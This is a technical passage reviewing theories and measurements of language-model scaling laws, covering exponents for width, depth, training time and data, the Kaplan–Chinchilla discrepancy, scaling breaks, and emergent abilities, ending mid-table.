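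Suppose the network already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to make its scores larger. Write each score as β times a fixed number, so that β measures the network's confidence. If the best token leads the second-best by Δ, the second-best receives e^(−βΔ) times the probability of the best. In most contexts this is soon negligible. What remains of the loss comes from contexts where Δ is smaller than about 1/β, so that the two tokens are nearly tied. If leads close to zero are about as common as slightly larger ones, the share of such contexts is proportional to 1/β, and so is the reducible loss. The slope of the loss is then proportional to 1/β², and since gradient descent changes β in proportion to the slope,

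dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ t^(1/3) and L − E ∝ t^(−1/3)

Halving the reducible loss takes eight times as many steps. Token frequencies do not enter the calculation.

It does need near-ties, which are common in natural text. For example, "my favorite pet is a" can continue with "dog" or "cat" about equally well. If the best token always led by the same Δ, the loss would be proportional to e^(−βΔ), and the same steps would give 1/t. The random walks don't meet this condition because a point's neighbours are exactly equally likely and all other moves are impossible, so their exponents neither support nor contradict the value of one third.

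The researchers tested the argument by training a one-layer network to imitate another with fixed weights. The loss fell roughly exponentially when the target probabilities were flat, and as a power law with an exponent close to 1/3 when they were sharply peaked. Adding power laws to the inputs or to the fixed network's weights did not change the exponent. When they removed softmax and trained on the squared error of the scores, the loss fell exponentially for data without a power law, and as a power law when the data had a steep enough spectrum. This comparison is good evidence that softmax can produce the power law without one in the data.

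The law holds only while β is large but still far below its final value, and it is unclear how long that period lasts for language. From an estimate of the entropy of text, Liu and colleagues calculate that the final value is at least 6.9, while the power law begins at around 4.6. Since β grows as t^(1/3), reaching 6.9 would take only about 3.4 times as many training steps as reaching 4.6. The final value could be higher, and the calculation assumes normally distributed scores, which real models need not have. Still, the calculation doesn't establish that the power law can last long.

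The direct evidence from language models is stronger. The researchers measured the loss of four Pythia models at 13 points in training and plotted it against the sum of the learning rates up to each point, which they consider a better measure of progress than the number of steps. After they subtracted a constant fitted separately for each model, the later parts of the curves fell on one line with a slope close to −1/3. Three OLMo 2 models gave similar results.

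The spread of the Pythia models' scores grew roughly as t^(1/3) at first, then stopped growing while the loss continued to fall at the same rate, which doesn't fit the derivation. The same thing happened in the small network with weight decay. The researchers think the weights were then changing direction instead of growing, but they haven't derived the exponent for that case.

### Layers that average out errors

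Each transformer layer adds an update to the network's representation of a token. If ℓ layers share a task equally and make independent errors, the errors partly cancel and the loss falls as 1/ℓ. Liu and Tegmark applied the same averaging argument to width.

Layers could also work together more productively, either by each building on earlier ones to form more abstract concepts or by jointly tracing a smooth path in many small steps, as a computer does when it calculates an orbit. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for signs of each in the Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers changed the representations of 99.6 percent of tokens by small, similar amounts. These changes were smaller in deeper models, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ, which counts against the idea that deeper models mainly add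 further levels of abstraction. Successive changes also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, unlike steps along a smooth path.

In small networks trained to imitate a 128-layer network, the loss fell as 1/ℓ when the target's layers had independent weights. When the target's layers all had the same weights, which makes the path smooth, the exponent started near 1 and rose to 3 with more training. An exponent of 1 could therefore also result from a smooth path and too little training, so the case for averaging depends on the measurements inside the models.

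*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that these measurements don't explain why the layers behave so similarly. It also notes that, in models with a simplified, linear form of attention, earlier work traced the power law in depth to a power-law spectrum in the data.

### One formula for width, depth and time

Liu and Gore add the three results together:

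L = E + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_t/t^(1/3)

where t again stands for the sum of the learning rates. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so at a fixed size, making it 1 percent wider means making it about 2 percent shallower. The best shape is the one where these changes cancel, which requires

c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ

The best ratio of width to depth is therefore a constant, c_m/(2c_ℓ). Both m and ℓ then grow as N^(1/3), and the loss due to model size falls as N^(−1/3). If each step uses new text, D grows roughly in proportion to t, so the data exponent is also 1/3. The rule 1/α_C = 1/α_N + 1/α_D gives 1/α_C = 3 + 3 = 6, so the compute exponent is 1/6. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute, versus 49 times under the refitted Chinchilla law.

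For the Chinchilla experiments, the fitted coefficients are 381 for width and 2.98 for depth, so the best ratio of width to depth is about 64. In a network with 64 layers and a width of 4,096, the limited width would add 0.093 nats to the loss and the limited depth would add 0.047. Ratios from 20 to 180 raise the reducible loss by less than 5 percent, which agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape matters little.

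Liu and Gore propose that current language models form a universality class, the physicists' term for a group of systems with the same exponents. Changing the training data or the details of the architecture would then change the coefficients, such as c_m, but not the exponents. In the superposition experiments, for instance, making more features active at once raised the loss proportionally but did not change its exponent. Theories that derive exponents from the data instead predict that the exponents will differ between corpora.

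Under this hypothesis, developers should focus on the coefficients. With a data exponent of 1/3, lowering the data coefficient by 10 percent has the same effect as adding 37 percent more data. The best number of tokens per parameter is the cube of the ratio of the data coefficient to the size coefficient, so it is very sensitive to errors in either one. For Chinchilla, Liu and Gore's fit with separate terms for width and depth implies 36 tokens per parameter, while their fit of the same runs with a single term for size implies about 24.

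### How well do the fixed exponents fit?

Liu and Gore mostly fitted the coefficients with the exponents held at their predicted values. Such fits can show that the formula is adequate, but not that other exponents would do worse. They also report fits in which the exponents were free:

| Quantity | Models | Predicted | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Pythia | 1/3 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Data | Chinchilla | 1/3 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
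| Data | Farseer | 1/3 | 0.35 ± 0.01 |
| Parameters | Farseer | 1/3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Width | Chinchilla | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Depth | Chinchilla | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |

Farseer is an independently trained family of models with 404 published measurements. The exponents for time and data are close to 1/3 throughout. Two of the other exponents, for parameters in Farseer and width in Chinchilla, are two to three standard errors below the prediction.

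The support for width and depth is weaker. For Pythia, Liu and Gore fitted three unknowns (the two coefficients and E) to only six models, after leaving out the two smallest. The six differ 29-fold in size, but size grows as m²ℓ, so width and depth each vary only about threefold if the shape stays the same. Many curves look like 1/m over that range. In Farseer, width and depth are exactly proportional, so their effects can't be separated. The Chinchilla experiments are the best test, but their result depends on the details of the fit. The paper on depth had obtained 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth from much the same data.

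Another concern is that Liu and Gore removed the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, a fifth of the total. They did this because the formula should hold only for large, well-trained models. But they chose how many points to remove by minimising the uncertainty of the fitted coefficients, which favours the selection that suits the formula best. Their check of the compute exponent also isn't independent, because they found the best model size at each compute budget by fitting curves that assumed exponents of 1/3, and then fitted the resulting losses with the exponent fixed at 1/6.

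The small transformers of Barkeshli and colleagues may be a counterexample. On web text, the size exponent was 0.35 with the standard way of setting initial weights and learning rates, and 0.50 with a method that adjusts them to the network's width. Such a change is supposed to affect only the coefficients. However, context length and batch size also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, and two-layer networks may be too small for the formula to apply. Liu and Gore themselves present universality as a hypothesis that needs further verification.

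### Steps or data?

In single-pass training, a falling loss could be due to either the extra steps or the extra text. Under the softmax argument, the steps are the more likely cause, because the loss falls slowly as the gradients shrink, and this would happen even with unlimited text. Liu and Gore infer that pretraining may be limited more by the number of steps than by the amount of unique data. Once a dataset is large and varied enough, further passes through the same text could keep lowering the loss.

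A dataset that is too small limits how far the loss can fall. Cagnetta and colleagues trained on each of their datasets for many passes, and the loss still depended on how much text the dataset contained. Liu and Gore's claim concerns much larger datasets, and they report no experiment that varies the number of training steps and the amount of unique text separately.

Another test is to vary the batch size. If the number of training steps limits the loss, doubling the tokens per step at the same learning rate should double the amount of text needed to reach a given loss. In practice, larger batches allow higher learning rates, which would offset part of this increase. Liu and Gore suggest that Pythia's large batches may partly explain why its data coefficient is twice Chinchilla's. With an exponent of 1/3, Pythia would then need eight times as much text as Chinchilla to make the data term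 equally small.

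## Do the theories predict the exponents that are measured?

Most of the theories derive the exponents from some property of the data, while the mechanisms inside the network fix them in advance. Their predictions for the reducible loss are:

| Theory | Size, α_N | Data, α_D | Compute, α_C | Optimal size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifold, no noise | 4/d | 4/d | 2/d | C^(1/2) |
| Kernel, fully trained, no noise | a − 1 | a − 1 | – | – |
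| Kernel, one pass through the data | a − 1 | (a − 1)/b | (a − 1)/(1 + b) | C^(1/(1+b)) |
| Quanta | α | α/(1 + α) | α/(2 + α) | C^(1/(2+α)) |
| Language statistics | – | γ/(2β), or 0.14 to 0.19 | – | – |
| Universal mechanisms | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | C^(1/2) |

As before, a and b are the rates at which the target's power and the kernel's eigenvalues fall with rank.

The theories disagree about whether the model-size and data exponents, α_N and α_D, are equal. The manifold theory and the universal mechanisms predict that they are, while the quanta theory predicts that the data exponent is always smaller. One can test this by measuring how the compute-optimal model size grows with compute C, since it grows as C^(α_D/(α_N+α_D)). Only the universal mechanisms predict that the exponents stay the same when the data change. For ordinary text, language statistics give a data exponent of about half the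 value those mechanisms predict.

### Measurements on text

| Models | Irreducible loss fitted? | α_N | α_D | α_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' transformers | No | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Chinchilla runs, original fit | Yes | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Chinchilla runs, refitted | Yes | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 |
| Farseer | Yes | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Two-layer transformers, 100-token context | Yes | 0.365 | 0.503 | 0.212 |

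Including the irreducible loss E in a fit changes the exponent by more than most of the theories' predictions differ. *Skaling* avoids needing a value for E by estimating how steeply the loss falls at each point, which the constant E doesn't affect. If the loss is E + A/N^α, its slope shrinks in proportion to N^(−(α+1)). On Farseer, the slopes followed powers of about −1.3 in both N and D, so both exponents are near 0.3 whatever the value of E.

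The same analysis also tests whether parameters and data contribute separately. In a sum like the Chinchilla law, the benefit of an extra parameter doesn't depend on the amount of data, but on Farseer it was about 35 percent larger with ten times the data. The solvable linear model of Maloney and colleagues predicts a much stronger interaction in the same direction. In their formula, the powers with which each resource increases the other's benefit add up to 1 − α, or about 0.7, while the measured powers add up to 0.2. So a sum of separate terms, which the universal theory assumes for large models, is close but not exact.

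### Why Kaplan's values differ from Chinchilla's

Kaplan and colleagues found that the optimal model size grows with compute as C^0.73, instead of the C^0.50 in the Chinchilla paper, and that loss falls far more slowly with compute than Chinchilla's results show. An optimal size of C^0.73 would require a data exponent 2.7 times the size exponent, and none of the theories in the first table predicts that ratio.

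Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of both conflicts to choices in the analysis. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, out of their parameter counts. In a network of fixed shape, the table grows in proportion to the width, while the rest of the network grows as the cube of the width. In Chinchilla's family, the table holds about 83 percent of all parameters when the rest of the network has a million parameters, half when it has 10 million, and less than 5 percent when it has a billion. Leaving the table out therefore distorts the sizes of small models most, and many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were small.

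Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models similar in size to Kaplan's, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. The optimal size grew with compute C as C^0.78 with the refitted constants and C^0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. For these, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

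Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, instead reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' set-up and corrected it step by step, with more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The exponent of the optimal size changed as follows:

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.86 | 0.84 |
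| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning rate declining over each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a score for every token, so it is as large as the embedding table. Warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its full value, lasted 1.57 billion tokens in the original set-up. That was longer than the whole compute-optimal run for some small models. Those models needed extra tokens to complete it, so large models looked better by comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, but the last row of the table matches their result without any decline in the learning rate.

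Counting accounts for between 38 and 48 percent of the total change in these experiments, but nearly all of it in Pearce and Song's analysis. The two start from different exponents reported by Kaplan and colleagues, the raw value of 0.88 and the value of 0.73 after correcting for batch size. Barkeshli and colleagues found the same effect of counting in two-layer transformers, without changing the learning-rate schedule.

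For the loss itself, the missing constant probably matters more than the counting. Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent was 0.057 before they corrected for batch size. Pearce and Song simulated models using a formula whose true exponent is 0.178, but got 0.069 when they fitted a power law without a constant. This accounts for about nine tenths of the gap between 0.178 and 0.057. Under the refitted law, about 39 percent of a loss of 3 nats is reducible, so leaving out the constant would by itself make 0.178 look like 0.07.

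How parameters are counted also affects tests of the universal theory. In Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer networks, most parameters are in the embedding table, so N grows almost in proportion to width. If loss fell as 1/width, the size exponent would be between about 0.7 and 1. With standard training settings, the measured average was 0.35. An exponent near one third is therefore not evidence for the theory in these networks, which may be too shallow for it to apply.

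### Are the size and data exponents equal?

Several theories imply the relation α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), although it is usually associated with the theory that networks learn discrete skills, or quanta. Kernel regression with noisy labels and the best ridge satisfies it, with α_N = a − 1 and α_D = (a − 1)/a. Havrilla and Liao's exponents for transformers on a manifold, α_N = 2/d and α_D = 2/(2 + d), also satisfy it, as do Dębowski's limits from word frequencies. Confirming the relation would therefore not establish that networks learn quanta. If measurements refuted it, that would be evidence against all of these theories as accounts of ordinary training.

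Michaud and colleagues checked the relation against exponents from many published studies. Most of the points from Rosenfeld and colleagues had a data exponent below the size exponent, as the relation requires. Chinchilla's exponents were slightly closer to the relation than to being equal. But some studies may have reported an exponent for training time instead of data, and Michaud and colleagues concluded that the results were too messy to show whether the relation holds.

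The original Chinchilla fit was slightly closer to the relation than to equal exponents, but the refit is much closer to equal exponents. With the original size exponent of 0.339, the relation predicts a data exponent of 0.253, and the fitted value was 0.285. With the refitted size exponent of 0.348, the relation predicts 0.258, and the fitted value is 0.366.

The result is similar for the growth of the optimal model size. With α near 0.35, the relation predicts that the optimal size grows as C^0.43. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the Chinchilla data from a published graph and obtained an exponent of about 0.50, with a confidence interval about 0.045 wide. That is more than forty times as wide as the interval Hoffmann and colleagues reported. One way to reproduce their narrow interval is to start the fit to every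 resampled dataset from the same finished solution, which keeps the results artificially close together. Even the wider interval excludes 0.43, and Porian and colleagues' final values of 0.50 and 0.52 are also above it.

For a kernel trained in one pass, the same interval would require b to be between about 0.9 and 1.1. That theory therefore predicts equality only in a special case, whereas the manifold and universal theories predict it for every dataset.

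The evidence that the size and data exponents are equal still depends on the training setup. When Barkeshli and colleagues set initial weights and learning rates according to the network's width, the exponents on web text were about 0.50 for size and 0.41 for data, and the optimal size grew as about C^0.42. These results lie between equality and the quanta relation, which predicts a data exponent of 0.33 and an optimal size of C^0.40. With standard settings, the data exponent was larger than the size exponent, although the context length and batch size also differed.

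### Images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues measured exponents for several kinds of data in 2020, with transformers of nearly the same design:

| Data | α_N | α_C | Optimal size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.070 | 0.048 | C^0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | C^0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | C^0.65 |
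| Video | 0.24 | 0.14 | C^0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.16 | 0.17 | C^0.69 |

These are historical values. The language fit has no irreducible loss term, so its exponents are not comparable with the others. The optimal sizes all grow roughly as C^0.7, which the researchers took as a regularity across domains. Later corrections for language make it doubtful that the exponent of 0.7 is a property of the data. In the mathematics row, the compute exponent is larger than the size exponent, which is impossible under the usual formula. The size and compute fits for mathematics also disagree about the irreducible loss.

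The image rows are more informative because they use the same photographs at different resolutions. The size exponent falls from 0.24 to 0.13 as the resolution increases. The manifold formula implies that the dimension rises from about 17 to 31, which is plausible because a sharper picture can vary in more ways. The researchers did not measure the dimension separately, so the result is consistent with the theory but does not test the formula.

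The image results are harder to explain with the universal theory, since all the models had softmax outputs and overlapping representations. Pixels may be too unpredictable for the theory to apply. The derivation of the one-third law requires sharply peaked probabilities, but the irreducible loss for the smallest pictures is about 3.1 nats per colour value, so even an ideal model spreads its probability over many values.

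Newer measurements outside language also vary. In 2026, Wadell and colleagues measured exponents of about 1 for parameters and 0.54 for data in models of molecules.

### What happens when researchers change the data?

Comparing unrelated datasets doesn't show which difference between them matters. A stronger test is to change one property of the data and keep the network the same. Bahri and colleagues did this with image datasets. Merging labels did not change a Wide ResNet's data exponent, but adding noise to the images or switching to another dataset changed it substantially.

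They infer that the network mainly learns the structure of the inputs, largely independently of the labels. This fits the manifold theory, because merging labels doesn't change the images, while noise adds directions in which they vary. It is also compatible with the kernel theory if the merged labels are spread over the kernel's directions in much the same way as the original ones. The result is harder to reconcile with the universal theory, in which no property of the data can change the exponents, although that theory was proposed for language models, not image classifiers.

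Barkeshli and colleagues' imitations of web text provide a similar test for language. The estimated entropy rose from 3.18 nats per token for real text to 5.40 for text made from token pairs, with text generated by small transformers in between. Across the same texts, the size exponent rose from about 0.5 to 0.98, while the data exponent stayed between 0.41 and 0.55.

None of the theories accounts for the whole pattern:

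- A noiseless manifold predicts equal exponents, but for the token pairs one is almost twice the other.
- The quanta relation works well for the token pairs, where a size exponent of 0.98 predicts a data exponent of 0.49 and the measured one was 0.55. It is too low for text from the two-layer transformer, where it predicts 0.33 and the measured exponent was 0.46.
- The universal theory allows the coefficients to change but not the size exponent. Text made from token pairs may be too unpredictable for the theory to apply.
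- The language-statistics theory attributes the benefit of more data to longer usable context. Text made from token pairs offers no benefit from context beyond the previous token, yet its data exponent was close to that of real text.

The last result suggests that something other than growing context can produce a data exponent near 0.5. It does not show that the same mechanism operates in both kinds of text, because the token-pair frequencies follow an approximate power law.

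### Is the data exponent of text about 0.16 or one third?

Cagnetta and colleagues predicted data exponents of 0.185 for children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia, and their measurements roughly agreed. Liu and Gore predicted one third for any text, and their fits to Chinchilla and Farseer gave 0.34 and 0.35. At an exponent of 0.16, halving the reducible loss takes about 76 times the data, compared with 8 times at one third.

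Part of the conflict could come from the fits, because Cagnetta and colleagues measured slopes of the raw loss, which includes the irreducible part. A law with an exponent of one third has a raw slope of 0.185 when 56 percent of the loss is reducible, and 0.141 when 42 percent is. If this is the cause, the raw slope should become shallower as the data grow. It did for the children's stories, although the limited length of the model's context window could also explain that.

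Training curves show how large the effect can be. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents of 0.037 to 0.06 for the loss of Pythia models against training steps. Liu and Gore obtained 0.31 to 0.37 for models from the same family, but they tested the models on different text, subtracted a separately fitted final loss from each curve, and replaced steps with the sum of the learning rates.

But the irreducible loss probably doesn't explain the whole conflict. Lufkin and colleagues' entropy exponents don't depend on it, and combining them with the Wikipedia value of β still gives a predicted data exponent of only 0.14 to 0.20.

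Liu and Gore suggest that each theory is right about a different stage of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens and softmax has little effect, so the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become sharply peaked and the one-third law applies.

If the two errors simply added up, we would expect the reverse order. In a sum of D^(−0.16) and D^(−1/3), the second term shrinks faster, so the curve would start steep and end shallow. For the exponent to rise, the error from limited context would have to stop mattering, which might happen once the usable context fills the model's window. At Wikipedia's β, going from 30 tokens of context to 2,048 takes about 2,800 times as much data. If the starting point is 100 million tokens of data, the window fills at roughly 300 billion, which is probably too late to explain an exponent near one third across the Chinchilla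 runs.

Existing experiments barely test the suggestion. Liu and Gore's first Pythia measurement comes after about 256 million tokens, more than the whole Wikipedia collection contains, and they left out the first one or two measurements of each model to avoid warm-up effects. Cagnetta and colleagues' usable contexts reached only a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained on each dataset many times over, whereas the Pythia curves follow single long runs. The two groups may therefore have measured the effects of different resources instead of different stages. Nobody appears to have published an independent test that follows one set of models from the first stage into the second.

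Other measurements favour neither value. Merrill and colleagues found data exponents of about 0.22 for transformers and hybrids with up to a billion parameters. Barkeshli and colleagues found exponents of 0.3 to 0.6 when they fitted each Chinchilla model size separately, and 0.41 and 0.51 for their own two-layer networks.

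## What do the theories say about breaks in scaling and abrupt abilities?

An exponent describes the straight part of a loss curve on logarithmic axes, and every straight part ends. The direction of the bend is a clue to its cause. If the loss is a sum of errors that each fall as a power law, the slowest-falling error eventually dominates, so the curve can only get flatter, and a curve that gets steeper must have some other explanation.

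### Four causes of a bend

The most familiar bend is the flattening of the raw loss as it approaches the irreducible loss E. When the data lie on a manifold of dimension d, this bend can appear only at very large model sizes. If the reducible loss falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters, cutting it by a factor F takes F^(d/4) times as many parameters. A tenfold cut takes 100 times as many when d = 8, 100,000 times as many when d = 20 and ten billion times as many when d = 40. Sharma and Kaplan therefore expect the logarithm of N_max, the largest size at which the power law holds, to grow in proportion to d.

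They tested this with their teacher and student networks by recording the size at which the loss reached 0.006, a stand-in for the entropy of real data. The logarithm of that size did grow roughly in proportion to d. But this result adds little to their measurement of the exponents, since a curve with a smaller exponent needs more parameters to reach any fixed loss.

Scaling can also flatten when a second resource becomes the limit. In the refitted Chinchilla law, the data term is 0.075 nats at 1.4 trillion tokens, and the parameter term falls to the same value at about 88 billion parameters. On a log-log plot, the reducible loss falls with parameter count at a slope of α, the parameter term's exponent, times that term's share of the reducible loss. The slope therefore halves from 0.35 to 0.17 by 88 billion parameters, and it is 0.11 at 880 billion.

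A finite stock of things to learn has the opposite effect. Suppose the ranked list of items ends at number M. After n items, the remaining loss is

Σ_(n<k≤M) k^(−(1+α)) ≈ (n^(−α) − M^(−α))/α

and its local exponent is α/(1 − (n/M)^α). For α = 0.35, the exponent has risen to 0.44 when the network has learned 1 percent of the list, and to 0.63 at 10 percent. This steepening is easy to miss in a real loss curve because M^(−α)/α is a constant. A fit with an adjustable E absorbs it, returning the right exponent and a value of E that is too low. The fitted curve then continues to fall after the real one has stopped.

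The fourth cause is the pancake-shaped manifold that Sharma and Kaplan suggest. Suppose it has d₁ wide directions of length 1 and d₂ thin ones of thickness w. While the network's cells are wider than w, the network only has to divide the wide directions, and the exponent is 4/d₁. Once the cells are as narrow as w, at N = w^(−d₁), the network must divide the thin directions too, and the exponent drops to 4/(d₁ + d₂). With eight directions of each kind and w = 0.1, the exponent falls from 0.5 to 0.25 at 100 million cells.

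### Fitting a break and predicting one

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can describe all of these bends. With one break it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/x₁)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Well below x₁, the last factor is close to 1, so the exponent is c₀. Well above x₁, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The value of f sets how gradual the change is. The pancake example has c₀ = 0.5, c₁ = −0.25 and x₁ = 10^8. One break requires six adjustable values, and each further break adds three.

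The formula fits many kinds of curves, including some that rise before they fall. But measurements taken well below a sharp break reveal almost nothing about x₁ or c₁, because the factor that contains them equals 1 there. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge this limit on extrapolation. A theory can improve on this only if the position of the break can be worked out from some other measurement, such as the size of the dataset or the thickness of the manifold. This already works for breaks caused by a second resource, because the developer knows how much data there is, but nobody has measured M or w for text.

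### Choosing examples

Developers can also change the curve deliberately. Suppose points on a line from 0 to 1 are labelled by which side of an unknown threshold they fall on. After D random points, the gap in which the threshold could lie is about 1/D wide, since most new points land outside the gap and don't narrow it. If each new point is instead placed in the middle of the gap, the gap halves each time and the error falls exponentially. Ten such points locate the threshold about as well as a thousand random ones.

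Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analysed a perceptron that learns from a pruned dataset. They found that it is best to keep the hard examples, those near the boundary between the classes, when data is plentiful, and the easy ones when it is scarce. The error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept if the ranking by difficulty is accurate and the fraction kept shrinks as the original dataset grows. If the ranking is inaccurate, the curve eventually returns to a power law. Image classifiers trained on pruned data also improved faster than a power law over the range tested, although most existing measures of difficulty worked poorly on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

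The exponential applies to the number of examples kept for training. Pruning mainly saves training compute, because someone still has to collect the discarded examples, and a pool needs about a thousand points to contain ten ideal ones near the threshold.

The quantization model, in which networks learn discrete skills in order of frequency, implies a smaller gain from pruning. Ordinary data contain far more examples of common skills than a network needs. If pruning leaves just enough examples of each skill, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the examples kept, and the data exponent rises from α/(1+α) to α. The loss still follows a power law, but with α = 0.35, halving the reducible loss takes 7 times as many examples instead of 14.

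### Repeating examples

When new text runs out, developers train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text. In their formula, the value of each further pass decays exponentially, and even endless repetition is worth only about 16 times the unique text.

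The quantization model suggests why there is a ceiling. A network learns a skill only if the text contains enough different examples of it, and further passes add none. If U is the number of unique tokens, data alone would allow a number of skills proportional to U^(1/(1+α)), and parameters alone a number proportional to N. Adding the reciprocals of these two numbers gives the reciprocal of the number actually learned, and so

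L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, credit this joint law to a 2026 essay by Michaud. They add one more adjustable value, ρ, which controls how sharply one limit gives way to the other:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

In both versions, L is the lowest loss that any number of passes can reach. Making the model larger lowers L until the data term dominates, after which only new text lowers it.

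Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. They tuned the number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay for each combination of model and dataset size. The benefit of extra text grew with model size, which cannot happen in a law that adds separate terms for model size and data. They fitted each law to the three smaller datasets and predicted the losses on the largest. The typical error was 0.031 nats for the Chinchilla form, 0.015 for the joint law and 0.006 for the version with ρ.

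These results are good evidence that parameters and data interact when data are scarce. They are much weaker evidence for skills, because the formula assumes the quanta relation between the two exponents instead of testing it. The fitted law also has an irreducible loss of only 0.306 nats per token, which is implausibly low for web text, so its exponents of about 0.14 for size and 0.125 for data are doubtful.

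The point at which repetition stops helping also depends on the training method. A 257-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens reached a loss of 3.88 with the usual weight decay and 3.42 with much stronger weight decay. Adding a second training task, in which the model predicts text after some of the preceding tokens are randomly masked, helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

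### A loss record is not a scaling curve

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use this loss as a shared measure of progress. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the published losses, excluding that of an internal model. In these fits, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

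The horizontal axis of this plot is the date, so what looks like a break in a scaling law may not be one. A scaling curve shows what happens when a developer gives one method more resources. OpenAI's models differ in size, data, architecture and training method, so each point may lie on a different curve. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

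With a fixed method and compute that grows by a factor g every year, the loss falls at a yearly rate of

α_C × (L − E) × ln g

Progress should gradually slow because L − E shrinks. For progress to become seven times faster at about the same loss, the logarithm of g must become seven times larger. For example, growth of 1.5 times a year would have to rise to about 17 times a year. Better methods can supply part of this growth, because halving the compute needed for a given loss is equivalent to doubling the compute.

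In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the sources of such gains by training small models with each combination of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed budget of 10^19 operations, better data had the same effect as 12 times the compute, and better designs the same effect as 3.7 times. They compared benchmark scores instead of losses because the training data differed.

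New methods can also change the exponent. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical design that is equivalent to 1.1 times the compute at 10^20 operations and 4 times at 10^25. If its advantage grew as a power law between those points, it would raise a compute exponent from 0.178 to about 0.198.

The cause of the acceleration is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of research and a stock of unused compute showed up together in the models from about March 2026. The measurement could also explain part of the change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the small test set and a change of tokenizer after GPT-4, but the tokenizer changed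 with GPT-4o in 2024, too early to explain a break in 2026. A larger share of code in the training data would be a better candidate, because it lowers the loss on code without making the model better at predicting other text.

None of the scaling theories could have predicted this break, because they do not address when people will find better methods or buy more compute.

The loss also doesn't determine what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that the loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of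 about 0.76, but nobody had derived that number beforehand.

### Smooth progress that looks abrupt

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models cannot predict it. Multi-digit arithmetic was a typical example. Some of this abruptness comes from how people score the answers.

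Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and mistakes are independent. If the error per step halves with every tenfold increase in size, a power law with an exponent of 0.30, the results are:

| Model size | Error per step | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 25% | 6% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% | 73% |

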